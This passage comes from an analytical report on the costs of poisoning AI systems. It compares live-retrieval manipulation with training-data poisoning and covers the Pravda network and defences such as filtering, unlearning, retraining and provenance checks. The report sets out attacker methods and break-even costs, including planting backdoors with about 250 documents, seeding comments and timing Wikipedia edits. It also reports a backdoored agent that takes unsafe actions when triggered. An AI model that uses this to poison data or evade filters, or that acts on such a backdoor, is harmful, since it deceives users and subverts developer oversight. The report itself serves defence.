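Chatbots can answer the same question differently, which makes it easier for a seller to show a client apparent results from a campaign that had no effect. In Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Mistral Large, a French model, answered one question about the war in Ukraine eight times. It sometimes found no evidence for a Russian claim and sometimes presented the claim as settled fact. If a chatbot mentions a brand in 10 per cent of its answers without any campaign, a seller who asks eight times has a 57 per cent chance of getting at least one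 mention to show the client.

A careful client can guard against this by asking more often. If a campaign raised the share of answers that mention the brand from 10 to 30 per cent, about 60 questions before and 60 after would usually be enough to detect the increase. The client could ask them all in a day.

### Fines and filters

These sellers have paid little in legal penalties so far. In June 2026, a market regulator in Beijing fined a GEO company 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) for inventing clients and honours in its own marketing. Yicai calls this the first administrative penalty in China's GEO industry, but it doesn't show what fine a company would face for planting false information in AI answers.

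China has no law specifically on GEO, but Yicai reports that existing advertising, unfair competition and criminal laws cover this kind of manipulation. China's internet regulator has made AI data poisoning a priority in an enforcement campaign. Beijing Youth Daily reported in June that cases were still rare. Local officials are new to the subject, and evidence is hard to preserve because a chatbot's answer may change the next day. If a seller had a 1 per cent chance (an invented figure) of a similar fine each year, the expected penalty would be about $70 a year.

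Poisoning through training would probably be even harder to punish, since years could pass between when a page is published and when it has an effect. The platforms that host the posts may not act either. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against r/poisonai, the group behind the false story that Donald Trump had died of rabies, because its posts were clearly satire.

Filters are a bigger threat to sellers than fines. On 17 October 2026, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek opened its search service to outside developers and said it would filter out GEO manipulation and low-quality AI text. Xun Kong (2026), in *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信*, points out that announcing a filter doesn't prove it can recognise every manipulation, but argues that part of the industry's profit comes from AI's poor judgement and may disappear as that judgement improves. An official of the China Advertising Association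 told Beijing Youth Daily in June that DeepSeek already gave official sources more weight than unlicensed accounts.

A filter on live retrieval can take effect immediately, but poison in a model's training usually stays until the developer retrains or replaces the model. For an attacker who expects to be caught, this persistence is the main advantage of poisoning training data.

### Which route the known cases took

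Reports of planted falsehoods often describe them as poisoned training data, but the dates usually point to live retrieval.

As a test, Germain published an article on a personal website in February 2026 about technology journalists who were good at eating hot dogs, with Germain in first place. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries were repeating it. They must have retrieved the page live, although Schneier (2026) discusses the test under a title that suggests training, *Poisoning AI Training Data*. No major developer could have collected the page, trained a model on it and released that model in a day.

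The test was easy to repeat, but it didn't always work. Google also repeated another claim Germain made up, about traffic police who hula-hoop. But Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take the hot dog title with a rival article and failed. Germain thinks this was because the BBC and several blogs had already written about the original claim, even though the BBC said it was false. Press coverage can also correct a false claim. When a reader of Schneier's blog asked the chatbot Grok about the contest on 25 February, it described Germain's article as a deliberate fake.

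The Reddit story about Trump reached DuckDuckGo's AI answers the same way. The false answer appeared in the same month as the posts, far too soon for the model to have been trained on them, although AdNews wrote that the model had "absorbed" the story. By August, DuckDuckGo seemed to have corrected the answer.

The route is less certain for bixonimania, an eye condition invented by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg. In early 2024, her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers released before peer review) about it. At least one preprint included a statement that the whole paper was made up. By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and ChatGPT were treating the condition as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

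Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment around Common Crawl and training, but also mentions in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that chatbots take real-time information from the internet. Neither article reports a test of whether the chatbots' answers came from training or live retrieval. The first answers probably came from retrieval, since a few months is very little time to crawl a page, clean it, train a model on it and release the model. Four documents is also far fewer than the number that failed to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment, though a model might learn an invented word from fewer examples because no other text competes with it.

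Later answers could have come from either web search or training data. By then, a peer-reviewed paper had cited the preprints as if the condition were real, which added another apparently reliable source to both. Researchers could have distinguished the two by asking the same models with web search turned off.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is the best-known campaign suspected of targeting AI systems. The French agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024 as a group of more than 190 websites spreading pro-Russian propaganda. Bergmanis and colleagues report that it published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, and Pulse-Z reports that it later published up to 23,000 a day. The network writes few of these articles itself. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes it as collecting material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin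 influencers.

Few people seem to read these sites, so the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network appeared to be aimed at chatbots. In March, the company NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of their answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes NewsGuard as saying that the network was infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots, though press reports often described this as flooding their training data.

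*LLMs grooming or data voids?* tested the theory in April 2025 and found much lower rates. The researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, using four sessions with each chatbot in Britain and four in Switzerland, which produced 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) referred to a Pravda site, nearly all of them from Copilot. Only four of the 34 used the site to support a false claim, but about a third of the other 30 presented it as one side of "conflicting reports".

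The references appeared almost entirely in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. The researchers therefore blamed "data voids", subjects with so little reliable coverage that a search finds mostly poor sources. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for choosing obscure ones and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation with those that repeated it.

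A data void doesn't rule out deliberate seeding, because a propagandist can find a gap and fill it, or invent an event that no honest outlet will cover. The researchers acknowledge that people may create some voids on purpose. Citations also can't show whether training played a part, since a model that has learned a claim can repeat it without citing anyone. The Digital Forensic Research Lab's audit is better evidence on training, but it shows only that a model had trained on such text, not that the model would repeat the claims to ordinary users.

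Later tests suggest that the choice of questions explains much of the disagreement. The Global Disinformation Index asked only about subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets barely covered. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, asked five leading models 6,000 questions and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Some questions came from Kremlin propaganda and others from ordinary news about Ukraine.

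| Test | Subjects | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims from the Pravda network | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | Widely debunked claims and very narrow ones | 5% |
| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | Only subjects with little or no mainstream coverage | 70% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 71% (Mistral Large) |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Kremlin narratives | Under 10% |
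| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Ordinary news about Ukraine | Lower still |

The tests also counted different things. The Global Disinformation Index counted answers that repeated a claim but warned the reader about it. Only about 20 per cent of Claude's answers and 34 per cent of Mistral's presented the claim as true. That is still far more than in the broad tests, so a propagandist may succeed mainly on obscure subjects that few people ask about.

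The type of AI product matters too. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard reported a test of six chatbots and four search engines on 30 propaganda-based questions (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots mostly debunked the false claims, but the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*).

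Blocking known propaganda sites helps less than one might expect. The Global Disinformation Index tested Claude with an exclusion list of 191 sites. These sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it, but the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 and 13 of the 34). The sample is small, but another study suggests a reason. For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders labeled 2,183 search results in nine languages. A blocklist missed most of the pages that supported Russian propaganda narratives, because mainstream sites carried them too.

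### One page can serve both routes

A page published for live retrieval can also end up in a training corpus at no extra cost. A seller or propagandist who already profits from live answers therefore doesn't need to earn anything more from poisoning training data. Lian Yunbo, who heads an AI centre at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, told Beijing Youth Daily that the two routes can reinforce each other. AI-written pages can be retrieved and cited, and later models can train on the results, until many sources seem to agree even though all of them copied the same text.

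For a typical seller, this bonus is probably worth almost nothing. Promoting CCTV's fake wristband took just over ten articles. Even if all of them entered a training corpus, they would be far fewer than the 250 documents the simplest backdoor required, and fine-tuning tends to weaken a planted brand preference.

The Pravda network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. If one in a thousand got into a training corpus (a hypothetical rate), that would be 3,600 documents. Deduplication would remove some of them, because the network mostly republishes other people's material.

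Using the same pages for both purposes also has drawbacks for the attacker. A campaign that visibly changes AI answers attracts attention, and developers can then exclude its sites from training, as Bergmanis and colleagues did with the Pravda network. Some sites allow crawlers that collect pages for live answers but block those that collect training data. A page that plants a backdoor contains nothing useful to a chatbot's users, so its author can't rely on live retrieval to cover the cost.

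### A break-even example

A small company wants chatbots to recommend its product, and each extra customer brings in $50 of profit. It can pay for live answers or for a training campaign. All the figures are invented:

- A live campaign costs $2,000 a month and has a 50 per cent chance of working. The company finds out during the first month and stops if the campaign has failed.
- If it works, it brings in 100 extra customers a month, worth $5,000, for six months. Then a filter removes the pages from the answers and the company stops paying.
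- A training campaign costs $10,000 at the start. It has a 40 per cent chance of getting enough pages into a corpus and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance that the effect survives to release. The overall chance of success is 4 per cent.
- If it works, it brings in the same 100 customers a month for a year, starting two years later. Each year of waiting reduces the value by a fifth, so a success is worth $38,400 today.

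| | Expected cost | Expected return | Expected profit | Chance of success needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live answers | $7,000 | $15,000 | $8,000 | 10% |
| Training | $10,000 | $1,536 | −$8,464 | 26% |

The live campaign does better mainly because the company can stop early. The company risks $2,000 to find out whether the live method works, compared with the full $10,000 for the training campaign. With a 4 per cent chance of success, the training campaign would have to bring in about 650 customers a month to break even.

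The live campaign's expected profit depends on how quickly the filter removes its pages. It falls from $8,000 to $500 if the filter removes them after one profitable month instead of six. An expected fine of $70 makes little difference.

If the pages from the live campaign had the same 4 per cent chance of working as training data, they would add $1,536 to the expected profit for free. The company should therefore spend no more than that to give them that chance. With only a dozen pages, the chance would be much lower, so the company should spend almost nothing on it.

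If better filters on live answers cut the live campaign's chance of success below 10 per cent, this company would do better to spend the money on ordinary advertising than on poisoning training data, which would still lose money. A government that didn't mind the wait and valued a planted claim at $250,000 might decide differently, because the same $10,000 training campaign would break even at a 4 per cent chance of success.

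## What filtering and repair cost the developer

All three views of seeding depend on what defence costs. If a developer can remove most poison for a few thousand dollars, attackers lose much of their advantage and activists impose little cost on the developer. Running a classifier over a corpus is cheap. It is much harder to train the classifier to recognise poison, to check whether text is true, or to repair a model that has already learned from the poison.

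### The computing bill

Developers measure computing work in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is an hour's use of a GPU, the type of processor used to train AI models. The costs below are based on prices of $2.50 per hour for an Nvidia H100 GPU and four cents per hour for an ordinary processor (CPU).

FastText, one of the cheapest classifiers, scores a page by the words and short phrases it contains. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced the DCLM-baseline corpus, used it as the quality filter. According to *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025), 80 CPUs can run fastText over 15 trillion tokens in 1,000 hours, which would cost about $3,200. The steps before classification are also cheap. *FLUX* measured 296 CPU-hours per terabyte of input for the DCLM pipeline, or about $12.

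Filtering with small language models costs more. To build FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024) had a large model score 460,000 pages and trained a small one to imitate the scores. Running the small model over 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 GPU-hours, or about $15,000. Deciding how to filter cost far more, since the experiments behind FineWeb's design took about 80,000 GPU-hours.

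In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They searched every document for 6,178 terms, then used a small language model to classify the roughly 8 per cent with at least two matches. They estimate that building and running this filter added 0.83 per cent to the computation needed for training. More than two-thirds of that went into preparing examples and training the classifier, which developers could reuse for later models.

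Filtering looks much larger relative to training when measured in GPU-hours. The filtering run occupied 80 GPUs for a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which is 18 per cent of the 15,632 needed to train one model. The GPUs may have sat idle while CPUs searched for the terms, but a developer who rents GPUs pays for idle hours too.

### Screening with a large language model

A large language model could look for subtler signs of poison, but having one read a whole corpus is expensive. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) wanted to limit a corpus to elementary-school material, and estimated that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu with Google's Gemini Flash would cost about $46 million. Their own model took only 800 GPU-hours to train. The labelling estimate is about $35 per million tokens for a corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens, so it presumably allows for long instructions or answers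 with every page, and a simpler check should cost less.

Developers usually have a large model label a sample and train a smaller one on the labels. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) used a 32-billion-parameter model to label 104.6 million documents, then trained a half-billion-parameter one to do the same job. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) found Claude 3.5 Sonnet too expensive to run over a whole corpus. A much smaller model detected text about weapons of mass destruction almost as well, scoring 0.94 against 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

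This table compares the cost of screening with the cost of training a model on the same text. The training costs are extrapolated from O'Brien and colleagues' run, assuming that cost rises in proportion to model size and the amount of text. The larger model is hypothetical.

| Screening method | Text screened | Cost | Compared with training a 7-billion-parameter model | Compared with training a 400-billion-parameter model |
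|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastText | 15 trillion tokens | $3,200 | 0.3% | 0.005% |
| Small quality classifier | 15 trillion tokens | $15,000 | 1.4% | 0.02% |
| Word search, then a small language model | 550 billion tokens | $7,200 | 18% | 0.3% |
| Large language model reads everything | 1.3 trillion tokens | $46 million | About 500 times | About 9 times |

Filtering makes up a larger share of the training cost if the developer discards much of what it screens. FineWeb-Edu kept 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained once on the kept tokens, running the classifier would add about 16 per cent to the training cost.

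A rough formula shows how large a screening model a developer can afford. Reading a token takes about two calculations per parameter, while training on it takes about six:

**Screening cost ÷ training cost ≈ (S ÷ 3P) × (tokens screened ÷ tokens trained on)**

If the developer keeps all the text, screening it takes roughly *S*/3*P* times as much computation as training on it, where *S* is the number of parameters in the screening model and *P* the number in the model being trained. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, called it prohibitively expensive to run their 9-billion-parameter labelling model over a whole corpus. The largest model they trained had 1.8 billion parameters, so screening would have taken about 1.7 times as much computation as training. For a 400-billion-parameter model, the same screening would add less than 1 per cent to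 the training computation if the developer kept all the text, or 7.5 per cent if it kept a tenth. The largest developers can afford much better screening than a university can, although a screening model that writes out its reasoning would cost more.

### Ten million false alarms

Suppose a corpus holds a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned. A filter catches 90 per cent of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the good ones. It therefore flags 225 poisoned documents and ten million good ones, so about one flagged document in 44,000 is poisoned. Checking them all at a minute each would take 83 people a full year.

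As in the earlier detector example, the developer can instead discard them all, which here means losing 1 per cent of the corpus. FineWeb-Edu contains less than 10 per cent of FineWeb, yet models trained on it did better on tests of knowledge and reasoning. O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter removed 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents, about 35 million. Most were probably harmless, since only about half of what the filter flagged in tests was hazardous, and hazardous text was far more common in those tests than on the web. Removing them lowered the model's average score on general tests by only half a percentage point.

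False alarms do more damage when they fall mostly on one subject. Chen and colleagues found that overly strict filtering for weapons information mainly hurt chemistry and biology. A filter that treated computer commands as suspicious might likewise remove much of the software documentation a coding agent needs.

Rathi and Radford reduced this kind of loss by filtering individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge from models while preserving knowledge of biology. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens harmed the models' knowledge of biology less than removing whole documents did. A similar filter might delete a planted comment and keep the rest of the page, but their experiments did not involve poison.

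A second check can also recover good documents that were wrongly flagged. If the ten million flagged documents average 1,000 tokens, checking them with a large language model would cost about $350,000 at the *LittleLearner* rate, compared with $35 million for the whole corpus. But the second check can't catch poison that the first filter missed, so if it identifies 95 per cent of the poison in the flagged documents, the combined catch rate falls from 90 to 85.5 per cent.

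### What the filter does to the attacker's bill

If a filter catches a share *r* of poisoned documents, and catches each one independently, the attacker has to publish more to get the same number through:

**Required volume = original volume ÷ (1 − r)**

A filter that catches half the poison only doubles the number of attempts an attacker needs. One that catches 90 per cent multiplies it by ten, and one that catches 99 per cent by a hundred. The table applies this to the earlier estimate for planting 250 documents through comments, at five euro cents per attempt.

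| Share of poison caught | Attempts needed on average | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 190,000 | €9,500 |
| 50% | 380,000 | €19,000 |
| 90% | 1.9 million | €95,000 |
| 99% | 19 million | €950,000 |

Each improvement in filtering raises the attacker's cost by more than the one before. Going from blocking 90 per cent of attempts to blocking 99 per cent adds €855,000, ten times as much as going from blocking none to blocking 90 per cent. The larger campaign is also easier to notice, since 19 million attempts is nearly 1 per cent of the number of pages in a monthly Common Crawl release.

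Filtering can also weaken an attack without stopping it. If a filter removed 99.5 per cent of the largest dose in Hu and colleagues' agent experiment, 2,500 documents would remain. In the experiment, 20 per cent of prompts led to an unsafe action at the largest dose and 1.4 per cent did at 2,500 documents.

### When the multiplication fails

A filter that can't tell poison from ordinary text rejects both at the same rate. If such a filter rejects 1 per cent of all documents, the attacker has to plant about 1 per cent more. Hu and colleagues warn that their more effective poison was written as ordinary text and left little for a filter to detect. Hazardous knowledge is easier to filter because it has a recognisable subject, whereas a poisoned page can be about almost anything.

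Developers also have few examples of real poison to test a filter on, so they may overestimate how much it catches. Chen and colleagues saw a similar problem when filtering weapons information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on their artificial test documents, but when they used it to double-check what the small classifier had flagged, the combined filter did not reduce the trained model's knowledge of weapons. They suggest that real documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

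The formula also fails when a filter catches or misses a whole campaign together, because extra pages don't help if the filter catches them all. If the filter misses one campaign in ten, the attacker pays the original €9,500 for a one-in-ten chance of success. The average cost per success is still €95,000, but the attacker can spend €9,500 at a time, or stop after one attempt.

An attacker who can test the text in advance does even better. If the developer publishes its filter and the campaign's text passes, the filter costs the attacker only the price of the test. Keeping the filter private helps, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how well the filter works.

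### Costs that developers already bear

A poison check can reuse much of the computation already done for ordinary quality filtering. Penedo and colleagues' quality classifier turns each page into a list of numbers that represents its content, then calculates a score from them. If a developer kept those numbers, it could calculate a second score, for poison, with almost no extra computation. Most of the expense would then be paying staff to collect examples of poison and keep the poison classifier up to date.

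Checking facts or code is much more expensive than filtering by format. Zhang and colleagues showed that public filters let through faulty code almost as often as ordinary code, because the filters assess format. To find the faults, a developer would have to run the programs or have a capable model work through them. Checking a factual claim requires a reliable source, which may not exist for an obscure subject.

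A check for planted errors would also flag a lot of ordinary material, because honest authors make mistakes too. Removing those mistakes could improve the model even if nobody had planted any errors, which gives developers another reason to pay for the check. At the *LittleLearner* rate, checking 15 trillion tokens would cost about $530 million. Checking only the 1 per cent where errors do the most harm would cost $5.3 million, and a large company might pay that for the improvement in quality alone.

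Activists want to impose this kind of cost because it rises with every document. But if developers would have paid for the check anyway, activists didn't cause the whole expense.

### Looking for poison in a finished model

Ordinary tests are poor at finding backdoors. The largest poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3 per cent for a clean model, so these scores alone would give a tester no reason to suspect poisoning.

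Testers can search for unsafe behaviour directly, but it may hardly ever appear without the trigger. The highest rate in those models without the trigger was 0.06 per cent of samples, and at that rate a tester would need about 5,000 samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. On a separate set of ordinary prompts, the rate was 0.0 per cent. Finding no unsafe behaviour therefore shows only that it is rare on the prompts the tester chose.

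Guessing the trigger is harder, because it could be almost any text. The developer has a better chance of finding it if they suspect a particular phrase or have found suspicious pages in the corpus. To find belief manipulation, a tester has to ask about the right company among millions and know how the model would have answered without the poison.

Hu and colleagues therefore favour checking an agent's actions before it takes them. A developer can limit the agent's permissions, run its commands in an isolated environment and require a person to approve risky ones. These controls work even if the developer doesn't know the trigger, but they wouldn't stop a chatbot from recommending the wrong product. They also protect against misleading instructions on live web pages, so only part of their cost is attributable to poisoned training data.

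### Unlearning

A developer who finds poison could try unlearning, which adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a small language model with 355 million parameters. Even when given every poisoned example and up to a tenth of the computing time used for the original training, no method worked against all the attacks.

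Further training on clean data undid most of the damage from one attack, raising the image classifier's accuracy from 69.6 per cent to 86.7 per cent, compared with 89.2 per cent for a model retrained without the poison. But it usually failed against attacks that caused errors on particular targets. Another method, which trains the model away from the poisoned examples, left the image classifier no more accurate than random guessing in the accuracy test.

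Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples move a model further than the same number of clean examples would, and in a direction that clean training does little to reverse. Their experiments on simpler models supported both claims. This may help explain why Souly and colleagues' backdoor faded slowly during ordinary training but quickly when they trained against the exact behaviour it triggered.

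Later research on unlearning is mixed. *MUBox* (2025) found that success varied greatly with the type of poison and the setting. *SoK* (2025), a survey, concludes that a common family of methods often suppresses information without erasing it, so further training on harmless data can bring it back. *Position* (2026) also says that unlearning often fails to remove poison, but it relies on Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiments, so it isn't independent evidence.

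*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) had more success with models that summarise text. Unlearning largely reversed the change in behaviour after an attacker had poisoned 10 per cent of the fine-tuning data. However, retraining one of these models took only 18 minutes and removed the effect completely, so their developers have little need for unlearning.

GPT-2 learned the poison during fine-tuning, where at least 1.5 per cent of the data was poisoned. A few hundred poisoned pages scattered through the pretraining data of a much larger model could be easier or harder to remove. Unlearning is currently too unreliable to justify accepting poison into the corpus.

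### Retraining

Retraining without the poison works only if the developer finds enough of it. Schoepf and Foster point out in *Potion* (2024) that developers may identify only part of the poison, and the rest can plant the same backdoor in the new model. If an attacker got 2,500 documents into the corpus for a backdoor that needs 250, the developer would have to find more than 90 per cent of them to keep the backdoor out.

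Each of O'Brien and colleagues' models took about five days to train on 128 GPUs, which would cost about $39,000 at the assumed price. At the same price, training the hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 25 million GPU-hours and cost about $62 million. The developer would also have to repeat the post-training and safety tests, and the delay could cost more than the computing. Anthropic describes the cost of training a second, differently filtered version of a frontier model as prohibitive.

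A company that discovers a minor backdoor is therefore more likely to train against the behaviour, block it in the product and remove the pages before building its next model. This costs much less than retraining, but it works only for behaviour the company has found. It also keeps the poisoned model in use for longer, which benefits the attacker.

### Whose spending matters

Together, defenders spend far more than attackers. If 50 developers each spent $15,000 on a classifier, they would spend $750,000 in total to stop a campaign that might have cost €9,500. Sharing a cleaned corpus could reduce that total, but it would probably still exceed the attacker's budget.

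This comparison doesn't tell an attacker whether to proceed. A profit-seeking attacker compares their own costs with their own expected return, and the catch rate that removes the profit is:

**Break-even catch rate = 1 − (cost without the filter ÷ expected return)**

Suppose a working backdoor would be worth €500,000. With a 10 per cent chance that it lasts until release and a discount of a fifth for delay, the expected return is €40,000 once enough documents are in the corpus. If the campaign costs €9,500 without a filter, a filter that catches 76 per cent of the poison removes the profit. A government that valued the result at €10 million would expect a return of €800,000, so stopping it would take a catch rate of almost 99 per cent. (The payoffs and the chance of survival are invented, and the calculation ignores the attacker's safety margin.)

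The developer has to decide whether the next improvement is worth its price. A $15,000 classifier that caught 90 per cent of this poison would add €85,500 to the cost of every similar campaign, so it would be worth buying even if the developer already spent far more on security than any attacker spent. The computing is cheap enough that the decision depends mostly on whether anyone can build such a classifier.

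Activists want poisoning to cost developers money, but screening adds only $15,000 to a $62 million training run, which gives a large company little reason to buy licences. Poison that forced developers to check every document for correctness could cost them hundreds of millions of dollars, but they would probably check only part of the corpus or leave the errors in rather than pay that much.

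## What provenance costs, and who pays for it

A content filter can only estimate from a page's text whether someone planted it. A developer can instead judge the source by who published the text, whether it has changed since, and whether a stranger could have added to it. This can work even on poison that reads like ordinary prose, which content filters handle worst. But most web pages come without a record of these facts, and a developer who rejects unknown sources also loses the legitimate text they publish.

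### Fingerprints for files

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file produces a different code, so someone with the original hash can check whether a later download is identical. Checking hashes stops the attack in which someone buys a lapsed domain and replaces its pictures, provided a maintainer calculated the hashes before the pictures were replaced.

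Checking hashes takes little computation, but it rejects many harmless files because websites often resize, crop or recompress their pictures. Carlini and colleagues had kept a 2018 copy of a dataset of 3.3 million captioned pictures. In 2023, 2.9 million of the pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the hashes of the 2018 copies. An attacker with $1,000 could have controlled at least 0.08 per cent of the dataset, or about 2,600 pictures. To keep those out, a strict check would discard 1.8 million changed pictures, nearly 700 for each one the attacker could have controlled. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes, but attackers can craft pictures that fool it.

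Hashes are also useless if nobody checks them. Two older datasets of celebrity faces already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them. LAION's largest picture list now has hashes too, as do the six datasets that added them after the researchers' warning. LAION (2024) released the revised list to remove links to illegal images, not because of poisoning, but Heise's *RE-LAION-5B* reports that the list stores a hash of each picture file beside its address.

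In April 2025, Common Crawl (2025) announced that it would publish hashes of its crawls on a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, and expected to do so later that year. Anyone could then confirm that a copy of the archive was genuine. But a page poisoned before the crawler arrived would have a hash as valid as any other.

### Snapshots that wait

Carlini and colleagues proposed copying Wikipedia's articles in random order over 24 hours to stop attackers from editing them just before a snapshot. Editors took an average of two and a half hours to catch vandalism, so an edit made at a random time would be live for about a tenth of the day. The researchers calculated that this would protect 89.5 per cent of articles.

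That leaves 10.5 per cent exposed, more than the 6.5 per cent success rate they estimated for well-timed edits under the old system. The two figures aren't comparable because the lower one was deliberately cautious, so they don't show how much a random order would help. An attacker with several accounts could also keep restoring the edit.

A delay looks more useful. Wikipedia could copy an article, wait a day and then apply any corrections trusted editors made in the meantime. Editors undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day, so a snapshot taken with a day's delay would contain a fifth as much vandalism as one with a five-minute delay. The text would be a day older, which hardly matters for a corpus whose newest pages may be more than a year old. The delay works less well for articles that get little attention, for languages with few editors, and for edits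 too subtle for people to notice.

### Comments, changed pages and unknown sites

Ordinary websites don't share a group of editors, so a developer has to decide how far to trust each part of a page. Graf and colleagues suggest that extraction tools either remove visitors' comments or filter them more strictly than the rest of the page. Removing comments would stop every planted comment that the tool recognised as a comment, and would discard much less text than dropping the whole page. In the two scans described earlier, between about 3 and 17 per cent of crawled pages had comments or a comment system.

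Removing what visitors write from training data would discard text that AI developers value. The Information reported that Reddit expected more than $66 million in 2024 from licensing its users' posts and other content to AI developers. On a forum, removing visitors' writing would leave almost nothing. Removing comments also doesn't help against poison on an attacker's own site.

The paper also suggests comparing copies of a page from different crawls and treating pages with new comments as riskier. A developer could go further and keep only comments still present in a later crawl, which would give moderators time to delete spam. But in recent Common Crawl releases, between 23 and 33 per cent of pages came from addresses the crawler had never visited before, so there was no earlier copy to compare.

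Many pages also change for harmless reasons. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded LAION-400M again about five months after its release, roughly 175 million of its 408 million pictures had changed, and they found no sign of an attack. If web text changes at a similar rate, most warnings about changed pages would be false alarms.

A developer can also train on less text from sites that let anyone post without an account. If it samples those pages at a tenth of the normal rate, an attacker who relies on them has to publish ten times as much for the same effect. That is as good as a content filter that catches 90 per cent of the poison, and nobody has to recognise the poison. But the developer also loses nine-tenths of the legitimate text on those pages.

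Domains that have recently changed owners could get a lower weight too. Registration records show when someone last bought a domain, but the buyer may be the previous owner. Carlini and colleagues found two domains that seemed to have new owners, but in both cases the original owner had renewed a lapsed registration.

For crawled data, the NSA and its partners recommend checking whether sites agree, for example by trusting a picture's caption only if many sites pair the same caption with that picture. This would stop a small campaign, but it would also reject accurate information that only one site has published. It could even favour the Pravda network, which spreads the same material across more than 190 sites.

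### Training only on permitted text

The strictest approach is to train only on approved sources. Researchers have built corpora this way for copyright reasons, and their results suggest how much it would reduce a model's performance. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of eight terabytes of mainly English text, all in the public domain or openly licensed. The text comes from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, old books and code.

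Two 7-billion-parameter models trained on this text performed about as well as Meta's first two generations of Llama models of the same size, and did especially well on code and academic knowledge. They did worse on some tests of everyday common sense, perhaps because the corpus contains few personal blogs, tutorials or pages about hobbies and sport.

Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) compared several corpora more directly in *open-sci-ref-0.02* by training the same 1.7-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens from each. HellaSwag is one of the common-sense tests.

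| Corpus | Main content | Average on 11 tests | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Filtered web pages under mixed or unknown licences | 57% | 67% |
| MixtureVitae | Permitted text with a lot of maths, code and synthetic material | 56% | 55% |
| Comma | Filtered text from the Common Pile | 50% | 53% |
| Common Corpus, English part | Permitted text | 47% | 45% |

Training only on permitted text lowered average scores by between 1 and 10 percentage points, so the choice of permitted text matters a great deal. MixtureVitae nearly matched FineWeb-Edu overall because it did much better on two tests that favour instruction-like text. On the other nine, FineWeb-Edu led by 64 to 59 per cent. Synthetic text also brings back the provenance problem, because the model that wrote it may have learned from poisoned pages.

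Permitted text is also scarce. To train on two trillion tokens, Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than their model on most tests. Repetition could also help an attacker. If each repeat had the same effect as a new document, 16 poisoned documents in a source repeated 16 times would have the same effect as about 250.

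Strangers can add text to some of the openly licensed sources in the Common Pile, including Wikipedia, question-and-answer sites and comments on software projects. Licence labels can also be false, because people sometimes republish protected works under an open licence. To avoid such copies, the team left out several large collections, checked the 1,000 largest web domains by hand and selected more than 2,000 YouTube channels. These checks established who had the right to share the text, but they didn't establish whether it was accurate or safe.

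Other languages have much less permitted text. *The German Commons* (2025) describes a collection of 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German, about 1 per cent the size of Llama 3's training corpus. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a 7.7-billion-parameter model. Most languages have fewer digitised books and public records than German. Graf and colleagues warn that an attacker could more easily supply a large share of the web text in a smaller language. Developers working in those languages therefore have the most reason to check sources, although they have the least text to spare.

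### What licences cost

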